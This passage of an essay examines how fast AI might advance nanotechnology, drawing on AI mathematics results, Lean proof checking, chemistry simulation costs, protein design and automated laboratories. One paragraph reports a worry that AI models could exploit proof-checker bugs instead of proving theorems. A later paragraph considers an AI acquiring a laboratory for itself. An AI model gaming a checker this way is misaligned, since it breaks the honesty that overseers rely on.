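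The twenty million figure comes partly from speed and long hours. Large models often generate somewhere around 100 tokens a second for a single user. At that rate, one copy takes 83 minutes to generate 500,000 tokens, so it does an eight-hour day's work about six times faster than a person. Running around the clock, it does about 17 days' work every 24 hours. Generating 10¹³ tokens a day takes about 1.2 million such copies, which together do the daily work of roughly twenty million people (1.2 million × 17).

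On these figures, the machine's serial speed is six times a person's. Some systems are faster, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and advertised as generating more than 1,000 tokens a second. A model that did expert research at that speed would be about sixty times as fast as a person, as long as it didn't have to wait for programs or experiments to finish. Drexler's figure of a million is still more than ten thousand times higher. A workforce of such models could explore an enormous number of ideas at once, but a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, would still take a noticeable amount of time.

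### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics shows what faster and better thinking can do by itself, because mathematicians need almost no experiments. AI systems have improved at mathematics very quickly, though some of the results are much better verified than others.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch considered the test saturated. A computer grades each problem by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one, so a model can get a problem right even if its reasoning would not hold up as a proof.

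The Erdős problems are open-ended by comparison. Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. More genuine successes followed a few months later. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, produced an apparently new proof of problem 728 and checked it by computer. But a score for the whole list means little, because some of the problems are famous and others have had hardly any attention, and somebody has to check each solution for originality and correctness.

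### What a computer check can establish

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program called the kernel can verify every step. Experts maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that before people trust Lean code from an AI, they should check that it states the right theorem, that it compiles, that it proves that theorem, and that the proof is valid.

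The statement can contain errors that are easy to miss. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For harder theorems, people may have to read thousands of lines to be sure what the statement means. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the most irregular part of the classification.

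These tests matter for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026, all from an unreleased model. By 12 November, according to Xena, OpenAI had retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Another 290 results had Lean code, but in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail the tests, but nobody had yet applied them systematically. The collection contains some impressive work, but not all 722 papers contain confirmed theorems.

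### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the important zeros of a particular function all lie on one line. If true, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

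A day later the organisations and volunteers behind Lean certified it, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
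- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. This addresses a worry that had grown during the year. Joachim Breitner, who created one of these checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. He had not seen an AI try this unless asked to.

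For practical purposes, Alpöge and Claude's proof is verified. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code states the real problem. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and also found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some press coverage is outdated. On the day of the announcement, International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* described the hypothesis as unverified, which was true for about a day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the code states the real problem.

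Human understanding is far behind. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, although the Lean proof does not have these gaps. Accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages followed within days, but AI did much of the writing. Neither had yet had a full independent review by people, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report on the shortened proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

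Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a second result on the same day, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of liquids and gases. They claim that an initially calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this result stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September. It is less secure than the Riemann proof because it depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not released when Hindustan Times reported the result.

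### What the proofs say about speed

The first ingredient of the Riemann proof dates from early October 2026, about six weeks before the announcement. The problem had been open for 167 years, but comparing the two periods doesn't measure machine speed. Few people spent those years working directly on the problem, and the six weeks of work relied on all the number theory produced in the meantime. Alpöge chose the approach, and had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps in areas where he was not an expert.

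That is better evidence of the quality of the machine's thinking than of its speed, because the machine produced ideas that an expert with a promising approach did not have. The announcement did not even give the version of Claude, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the company gained from fast serial thinking and how much from running many copies.

The later effort to shorten the 17 million lines offers weak evidence, from one annoyed commenter, that copies help a great deal with work that people can divide up. Volunteers found that deleting code the final theorems didn't use would remove about 8 percent at most. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, which they had rewritten with Claude. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report on the rewrite, quotes a commenter who said he was about 70 percent of the way to a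 short proof of his own. He was using a single AI agent on a $100 subscription because additional agents used up his weekly allowance too quickly. He complained that Anthropic's engineers had beaten him with a faster service and as many agents as they liked.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, many forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky sees the result as a warning and argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

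The condition in that phrase is hard to meet in nanotechnology. A mathematical AI can make thousands of bad attempts because a proof checker will reject them quickly and reliably. Chan and colleagues credit this kind of fast feedback for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and they warn that fields such as biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Nobody has an equivalent checker for molecular machines, and simulations have given conflicting results even for a single tool for placing carbon on diamond. A machine that could propose a million such tools in an afternoon would still need a way to find out which ones work.

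## How much can be designed by calculation alone

A machine that could calculate which molecular tools work would not have to build and test the ones that don't. Engineers already do some of this when they simulate how aircraft wings bend and build only the designs that pass. Drexler thought designers of molecular machines could replace much more of their testing with calculation.

### Safe margins

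Drexler's argument begins with a difference between science and engineering. A scientist who proposes a law of nature claims that it holds exactly and everywhere, so one good experiment can refute it. An engineer claims much less, for example that the stress in a suspension bridge's cables will stay below the stress that would break them. She doesn't need to know either figure exactly. If her calculation could be off by 20 percent, she can make the cables 50 percent stronger than the calculation requires. Drexler points out that engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's theory of gravity, even though Einstein's replaced it, because the difference is too small to matter.

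He concluded that people can foresee some technologies long before anyone can build them. For example, scientists predicted how sharp the Voyager probe's pictures of Saturn's rings would be while its cameras were still drawings. Nobody can predict what scientists will discover, though, since anyone who could would already know it.

Exploratory engineering, the method of *Nanosystems*, relies on this kind of foresight. Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed a century earlier that rockets could leave the Earth (quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*). According to the essay *Theoretical Applied Science*, which uses Drexler's other name for the method, it allows only simple designs with conservative margins, based on mature science. This excludes wormholes, because the theory is too new, and dramatic improvements in weather forecasting, because they would require new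 science. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that *Nanosystems* met a more conservative standard of proof than *Engines of Creation* and covered a smaller range of materials and uses.

Drexler thinks molecular machines can be designed before anyone can build them, as Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings were. Nobody could make the bearings for another three hundred years, but the design worked because slow machines depend mostly on geometry and leverage, which Leonardo understood. His flying machines could never have worked as drawn, because he had no science of aerodynamics. Drexler is right if chemists can predict how bonds behave as well as Leonardo could predict levers.

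As Drexler acknowledges, the method can show that a machine is possible without showing how to make it. In the mid-1950s, he writes, physicists could see that microcircuits were possible, but they could not have foreseen the many tricks that manufacturers would need. He also credits "enlightened trial and error" with most advances in engineering. His claim that exact parts would make most experiments unnecessary assumes that somebody already has assemblers to make those parts. Richard Jones, the physicist who prefers soft machines, takes a similar position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He finds no obvious errors in Drexler's book and no obvious violation of physical law, but he sees difficulties.

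Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes combining exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. For instance, researchers could estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs that match human ability, and then with AIs that work a hundred times faster. Epoch could think of only one public example of such a study, which was about solar power.

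### How little data a superintelligence might need

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the bolder claim that even Einstein used evidence inefficiently, and that a better mind could learn far more from the same observations. In the story, people on Earth receive a message from space at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it almost repeats itself after 16,384 bits, and they work out that it is a picture. They then deduce a surprising amount of physics from very few frames.

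Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. titotal disputed this in a post, arguing that Newton's law is much shorter to write down and much easier to compute, and fits a falling apple just as well, so the frames would give no reason to prefer relativity. This is a good objection to the example, although Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration.

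The disagreement about the apple hardly matters for nanotechnology. The story is about discovering the laws of physics, but any AI that can read a textbook already has the laws that govern chemistry, and the difficulty is in solving the equations.

### What exact calculation costs

One equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, covers nearly all of chemistry. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of a molecule's electrons. Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points altogether. One electron needs 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need 1,000 × 1,000, because they repel each other and the computer has to consider every pair of positions. N electrons need

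1,000ᴺ = 10³ᴺ

numbers. A water molecule has ten electrons and needs 10³⁰. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons and need 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times more memory could handle two more electrons. Real programs use cleverer methods than a simple grid, but for molecules in general, every known exact method on an ordinary computer still has a cost that grows exponentially.

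Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, or DFT, which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, or how thickly the electrons are spread at each point. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines a molecule's lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the full formula for getting the energy from the density. Chemists have to approximate one part of it, the exchange–correlation term, which describes how electrons avoid one another.

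Coupled cluster keeps the wavefunction but mainly accounts for how electrons influence each other in groups of two and three. For most stable molecules, the standard version is accurate enough that chemists use it to check DFT.

The cost of ordinary DFT grows roughly as N³, where N is the size of the system, and the cost of standard coupled cluster grows as N⁷. Doubling the system therefore multiplies the cost by 2³ = 8 for DFT and by 2⁷ = 128 for coupled cluster. If each method took an hour for 20 atoms, larger systems would take this long:

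| Atoms | DFT | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 40 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 80 | 2.7 days | 1.9 years |
| 160 | 3 weeks | 240 years |

With a million times more computing power, DFT could handle 100 times as many atoms in the same time, but coupled cluster could handle only about seven times as many.

These exponents can be reduced, though, because electrons that are far apart barely affect each other, and a program that takes advantage of this can skip most of the work. In 2013 Christoph Riplinger and colleagues used such a shortcut to run coupled cluster on an entire small protein with 644 atoms. Without the shortcut, the calculation would have taken about four million years by the rule in the table. A mechanosynthesis reaction directly involves only a few dozen atoms, so good calculations of single reactions are feasible.

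Simulating how atoms move is harder to speed up. A program usually recalculates the forces on the atoms about once every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of simulated time. At that rate, a microsecond of movement takes a billion steps. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so more computers can share the work within a step but can't run the steps at the same time.

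### Margins in chemistry

Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 0.06 electronvolts makes a reaction about ten times faster. Popular versions of DFT often get barriers wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts, which changes the predicted speed by a factor of fifty to two thousand.

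A designer who followed Drexler's advice would pick reactions for which errors of this size don't matter. Suppose a tool may go wrong only once in a million tries, and one unwanted reaction competes with the right one but is otherwise equally likely. The barrier to the unwanted reaction then has to be higher by

ΔE = k_B T × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.36 electronvolts.

If the calculated difference could be off by 0.2 electronvolts, the designer should look for one of at least 0.56. Differences this large are plausible, since a bond between two carbon atoms has a strength of about 3.6 electronvolts. Like the bridge engineer's thicker cable, the extra margin lets the designer tolerate a mediocre calculation.

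This is the best argument for designing by calculation, but it has two weaknesses. An assembler needs reactions with wide margins for every kind of bond in its parts, and Smalley's doubt about how many suitable reactions exist applies here too. The designer also has to think of every unwanted reaction, because a calculation can't reveal a reaction that nobody included. CBN's tool for placing carbon had almost no margin, and the calculation pointed to the wrong bond.

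### titotal's objection and the replies

In his 2023 post on nanobots, titotal tells readers to "forget the dream of advances in theory rendering experiment unnecessary". He argues that the exact equations are too hard to solve, so physicists need approximations, and these also require a lot of computing power as systems grow. He expected machine learning to speed up some calculations and make some larger ones possible. But even good calculations can turn out to be useless, as the Nanofactory Collaboration's did when its experimenters failed to get clear images of diamond.

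Other critics add that a good approximation has to be fitted to laboratory data. When two approximations disagree about a new kind of reaction and the exact answer can't be calculated, somebody has to try the reaction. The post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that an AI could not gather the data it needs in secret through experiments on unrelated things, because most of what it would need to learn is specific to nanomachines.

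Calculations can sometimes replace laboratory data, so the claim about laboratory data is too strong as a general rule. Coupled cluster contains nothing fitted to experiments, and it can give nearly exact answers for small molecules. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft trained a neural network called Skala on a large collection of these answers to supply the missing term in DFT. Skala's typical error for the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into atoms was about 0.04 electronvolts, which chemists regard as good enough for most purposes. It needed about as much computation as simpler versions of DFT. An AI could continue this kind of work without a laboratory. But standard coupled cluster is least reliable when bonds are stretched nearly to breaking, as they are in mechanosynthesis. Other methods can handle those cases, but the exponential growth in computation limits them to much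 smaller systems.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied under titotal's post that the important question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, not how fast human research was going. He divided the possible obstacles into insight, experiments and computing power. He thought insight would come easily to so many superintelligences, but he was unsure which of the other two would slow them more. Because nobody knows how much of each the job requires, he spread his guess over many orders of magnitude. A million superintelligences could do many orders of magnitude more research than people have done so far, and he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that this would be enough.

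titotal's guess was still no. He expected a long search in which simulations would narrow down the candidates and experiments would have to test the rest. He put the chance that a self-copying factory made of diamondoid is possible at all at no more than 10 percent, although he was over 95 percent confident that some self-replicating machine could be more impressive than bacteria. None of these numbers comes from a measurement, as Kokotajlo admitted about his own.

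Kokotajlo's reply is a good answer to anyone who is sure that superintelligences would fail. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky's one-week timeline, because Kokotajlo was thinking of a few years, with experiments and a whole country of people helping.

Both men doubted that the first such machine would be made of diamondoid. A commenter, Muireall, pointed out that softer parts would drift, each step would succeed only some of the time, and the system would need machinery for repair and recycling, much as a cell does. Such a system may be no easier to design. Yudkowsky commented in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Dropping diamondoid avoids some very difficult chemistry, but softer parts would be harder to predict, and Drexler's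 case for calculation relied on parts that are easy to predict.

### Machine-learned force fields

A force field is a formula for the forces on atoms in any given arrangement. Traditional ones treat bonds roughly as springs, which makes them fast, but most can't describe a bond breaking. A machine-learned force field is a neural network trained on millions of DFT results to predict what DFT would give for a new arrangement. It can be thousands of times faster than DFT, and its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

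In May 2025 Meta and its academic partners released Open Molecules 2025, a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion hours of processor time. This supports the view that AI will speed up design, because anyone can now reuse the results without paying to run the calculations again.

These networks are much less reliable for arrangements unlike those in their training data. Bowen Deng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used force fields for solid materials and found that all three underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, around defects, and along the paths atoms take through a crystal. The training data had come mostly from atoms near their resting positions, so the networks had learned an energy landscape whose slopes were too gentle. A mechanosynthesis tool works at a surface, with bonds under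 strain, so the networks would probably underestimate energies and forces there too. Deng and colleagues also found that a small amount of extra training data could correct much of the error, because the error was systematic.

An AI could produce that extra data with more DFT calculations, so fixing this particular weakness doesn't require a laboratory. A network that imitates DFT runs thousands of times faster, but it also copies DFT's mistakes. If DFT predicts that the wrong bond will break, a perfect imitation will make the same prediction.

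### Proteins as a test

Yudkowsky's week-long scenario from 2008 begins with designed proteins, which serve as crude tools for building better tools. The AI would have to predict what shape each protein folds into, how the folded proteins fit together, and whether the result does its job, with time for very few failed attempts. Researchers have since made enough progress with proteins to test part of this scenario.

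In 2008 many people doubted that even the first of these predictions was feasible. A chain of several hundred amino acids could fold in an astronomical number of ways. Computer scientists had proved, at least in simplified models, that finding the best fold is intractable in the worst case.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020. It competed in a contest where teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and the next best team's was almost three times as large. Yudkowsky later said that after this result he heard less from the people who had doubted that a superintelligence could solve protein folding.

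His satisfaction was justified: AlphaFold succeeded without an exact calculation, a planet-sized computer or a superintelligence. The worst-case proofs turned out not to matter much, because evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, and a designer can likewise choose designs that are easy to predict. So a problem isn't necessarily hopeless just because solving it by exact quantum calculation would take too much computing power.

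AlphaFold also learned from laboratory measurements, including roughly 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had been filling since 1971. The archive's managers estimate that a structure costs about $100,000 to measure, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related proteins in other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together from one species to another, which gives clues to the protein's shape.

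That supports titotal's side for stiff machines. There is no archive of 170,000 measured mechanosynthesis reactions, and a diamond gear, unlike a protein, has no evolutionary relatives to compare it with. For the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario, making soft tools, scientists have already collected helpful data, and an AI can download it for free. That data is of little use for the later step from soft tools to stiff ones.

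### Designing new proteins

Protein designers look for a chain that will do a given job, whereas people predicting structure start with a chain and work out its shape. The most common test is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, because this is useful in medicine and fairly easy to measure.

Success rates have risen quickly. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually far fewer than 1 percent worked. In 2023 the same laboratory introduced RFdiffusion, a neural network that generates protein shapes much as image generators produce pictures. The laboratory tested fewer than 100 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent worked. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, which uses AlphaFold to guide the design, and reported that between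 10 and 100 percent of designs worked, depending on the target.

Antibodies are harder to design because they grip their targets with floppy loops. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. The company reported that about 16 percent of its designs stuck to their targets, and that half of the targets had at least one design that stuck.

Sticking to a target is simpler than what an enzyme does. An enzyme has to hold the reacting molecules in the right position and speed up a reaction, which is closer to what a molecular tool must do. Dina Listov and colleagues (2025) designed enzymes for a reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to perform, and the best of them worked about as well as typical natural enzymes. Unlike earlier teams, they did not need to screen a large library of variants, although they built their designs from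 pieces of natural proteins. This is strong evidence that calculation can replace a lot of trial and error, even when a protein has to carry out a reaction. However, the reaction was an easy one that chemists had studied for decades as a favourite test case.

Moving machines are further behind. Alexis Courbet and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had designed protein rotors that assemble around protein axles. The parts fitted together as planned, but the rotors had no motor, so any turning came from random jostling by heat.

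At these success rates, an AI would still need experiments. Suppose a simple machine needs ten different protein parts, and each design has an independent 20 percent chance of working. An AI that ordered one design for each part and tested nothing would get a complete working set about once in ten million attempts. If it ordered 20 designs for each part and tested them all, it would have about an 89 percent chance of finding a working version of every part. That is a modest order of 200 proteins, but somebody would have to make and test them, and then find out whether the ten selected parts worked together.

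## How fast experiments and construction can go

Making and testing 200 proteins in a laboratory takes about the same time whether a person or a machine designed them. Faster thinking therefore shortens only part of the research, and a formula from computing gives the overall speedup.

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. In its modern form, Amdahl's law is

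speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that goes to the accelerated work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

In the earlier example, human scientists need thirty years to develop advanced nanotechnology. If thinking takes up only 60 percent of that time, physical work takes the other 12 years. A machine that thinks ten times faster would then finish in 13.8 years, and one that thinks instantly would still need 12. The first tenfold increase in speed brings most of the benefit, and going from a hundred times human speed to Drexler's million saves only about two more months.

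Thirty years is about 11,000 days, so the machine could finish in three days only if the work it did not speed up took up less than 0.03 percent of the original time.

### Fewer, faster and simultaneous experiments

In this example, human scientists would spend 12 years on physical work. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, run more of them at once, and choose quicker ones, and these savings multiply. If the machine needs a quarter as many experiments, runs four at a time instead of one, and halves the length of each, the work goes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times faster and takes four and a half months. To finish in three days, the machine would have to work about 1,460 times faster, which requires a factor of a little over 11 from each of the three savings.

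Protein designers have already reduced the number of tests they need to find a design that works. When their success rate rises from 1 percent to 20 percent, they need a twentieth as many. The physical share of the work therefore isn't fixed, so Amdahl's law can't prove that a superintelligence would need 12 years, because that calculation depends on a fixed share.

Adding laboratories stops saving time when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If building an assembler requires at least n such rounds, and each takes time t, the work takes at least n × t. In his 2008 scenario, Yudkowsky noted that some companies promised to deliver custom DNA within 72 hours. At that rate, there is time for two rounds in a week.

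A machine with enough laboratories could avoid some of the waiting by running the follow-up experiments for every possible result in advance. If each round has ten possible results, covering the next two rounds takes about a hundred experiments, but covering the next six takes about a million. This also works only when the later experiments don't use something that the earlier ones produce, such as a molecular tool, which has to exist before anyone can test what it builds.

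### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, offered a way to think about these limits. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking how much extra intelligence adds, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

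Amodei lists five factors that could limit how fast an AI makes progress. First, cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many good theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, laws and habits would slow down an AI that respected them. Fifth, physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light. Amodei expects these factors to hold AI back most at the beginning. Later, AI could find ways around some of them, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

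Amodei's estimate for biology assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that these copies would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a lack of insight holds biology back more than a lack of experiments.

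He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first is at least as fast on average. These views are consistent if experiments and new equipment cause an unavoidable delay, after which progress can be very fast. Such a delay is also the main obstacle to inventing nanotechnology in a week.

Amodei calls the estimate a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI. He has not become more cautious about what AI can do. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, and in September 2026 he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar figure for technology as a whole, a century of progress in a decade.

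Biology may be a poor guide to nanotechnology, though. Amodei thinks most of the big discoveries in biology are independent, so many teams can pursue them at once. Nanotechnology would advance more slowly because each generation of molecular tools depends on the one before.

Mechanosynthesis researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. The reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second. CBN's researchers spend their time preparing surfaces, cooling equipment and taking images, and a better engineer could probably speed up all three. I think this is the best physical reason to expect nanotechnology to develop faster than medicine.

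### Narayanan and Kapoor's slower world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect real-world conditions to determine how fast AI changes society. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quotes their prediction that AI's large economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into three stages, which the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal software. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system itself. They think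 this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself.

This argument is convincing for most products, but slow diffusion wouldn't hold back a government or a machine that wanted assemblers for itself, because it would need only one laboratory and no customers. Deployment still matters, though. Somebody would have to put the AI in charge of that laboratory or fail to stop it from getting one, and people can refuse or keep watch.

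### The A-Lab

Robots could do laboratory work around the clock. The best-known attempt at this is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Software chooses the recipes, interprets the X-ray patterns and changes the recipes that fail. In November 2023 its creators reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, it did 21 experiments a day.

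Chemists soon disputed the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none were new. Many errors came from overlooking disorder. The A-Lab's targets were crystals in which each element has its own set of positions, but in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random, and X-rays may not show the difference. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. In other cases, a mixture of known substances explained the X-ray pattern better than the new compound did.

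In January 2026 the A-Lab's creators, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published *Author Correction*, in which they explain that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 compounds and called the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this second check, but it used the same X-ray patterns as the first, so the 36 are less certain than they sound.

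The robots worked well, but the software that interpreted the results was the weak point, and Leeman and colleagues name it as one of the bottlenecks of automated discovery. A researcher quoted in Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine, blamed the hurry: "Faster really isn't always better". If a fast machine misreads its results, it will quickly choose the wrong next experiment.

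The A-Lab also shows that design can be much faster than testing. Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At 21 experiments a day, the A-Lab would need 287 years to try each one once.

### AI systems that direct experiments

More recent systems choose the experiments themselves. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit, described Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. It chose ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which had the desired effect on cells in a dish.

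In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported on an experiment in which GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, which the laboratory tested in six rounds of about 6,000 each. The companies said GPT-5 had cut the cost by about 40 percent. This supports the view that a machine can replace a long series of experiments with a few large batches. But GPT-5 was adjusting a process that already worked, and each test was cheap, small and easy to measure.

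Claude has run a similar campaign in protein design. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two versions of the model each had a success rate of more than 20 percent across 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. The rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 percent, so someone who needed a part for a target where every design failed would have to do another round.

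### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic made a bolder claim on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which describes how Claude searched DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. Together they worked almost 20,000 hours, equal to more than two years of continuous work by one agent. Anthropic says the same analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

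One agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the gene for an odd reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Similar repeats had led scientists to CRISPR. The enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only that Claude seems to have been the first to recognise that the repeats and an additional protein belong with the enzyme.

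A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had worked on it for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as calling the two results "essentially the same finding". He had put drafts of his unpublished dissertation into his private Claude account.

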